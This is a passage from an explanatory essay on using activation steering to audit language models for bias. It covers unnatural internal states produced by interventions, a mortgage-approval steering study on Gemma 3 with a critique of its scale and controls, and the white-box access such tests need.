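Steering also raises the problem of realism, because it may produce a state that no text could, just as switching an attribute may produce a record of a female "Husband". Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

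In their experiments, three common kinds of intervention, including one based on average differences, moved internal states away from the natural ones. This can be harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect the later layers. It can also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't, much as impossible applicants triggered the unused part of the hypothetical recruitment model's formula.

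Such interventions can be large, as in the mortgage study *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). The researchers gave Gemma 3 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Across 1,500 pairs, the model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-sounding names and 27.3% of those with White-sounding names, and its decisions differed in just 22 pairs. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two versions, and added multiples of it when the model processed 32 approved applications with White-sounding names. Adding 40 times the average difference in the middle layers turned almost all of these approvals into rejections. Steering applications with Black-sounding names in the opposite direction had little effect.

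The average difference was about 1% of the size of the internal state, so multiplying it by 40 makes a change of about 40%, far larger than any name in the study produced. The experiment therefore raises a reasonable security concern, that the model contains something an intervention could exploit, but it doesn't show that the model treated any applicant unfairly. The effect also reversed direction in Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 stopped giving coherent answers.

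As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number makes a smaller change to the model. A fairer control would use changes of equal size, as the reworded texts in the previous section did.

Cyberey and colleagues are more careful about the size of the change, because k keeps it within the range they observed. But they observed that range at the end of prompts that asked about gender, where the signal is probably strongest, and then applied it to every word of a loan application. They acknowledge that the scale may not suit the texts in a real audit. For one model in their 2025 study, the neutral point also failed to transfer to a new set of sentences. Most of the sentences fell on the female side until the researchers recalculated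 the average. An auditor could check for this by recording the model's internal states on real applications from men and women, and could then limit λ to the range those states cover.

### Who can run these tests

Steering and the derivative tests, as published, require *white-box access* to the model's weights and internal states. Cyberey and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. An outsider auditing a commercial hiring system usually doesn't have this access, which is why Maughan and colleagues say journalists can't use their method. The company could run the test itself, but it would then choose the sentences, the layer and the scale. For Saul-7B, a different choice reduced the score by three-quarters.
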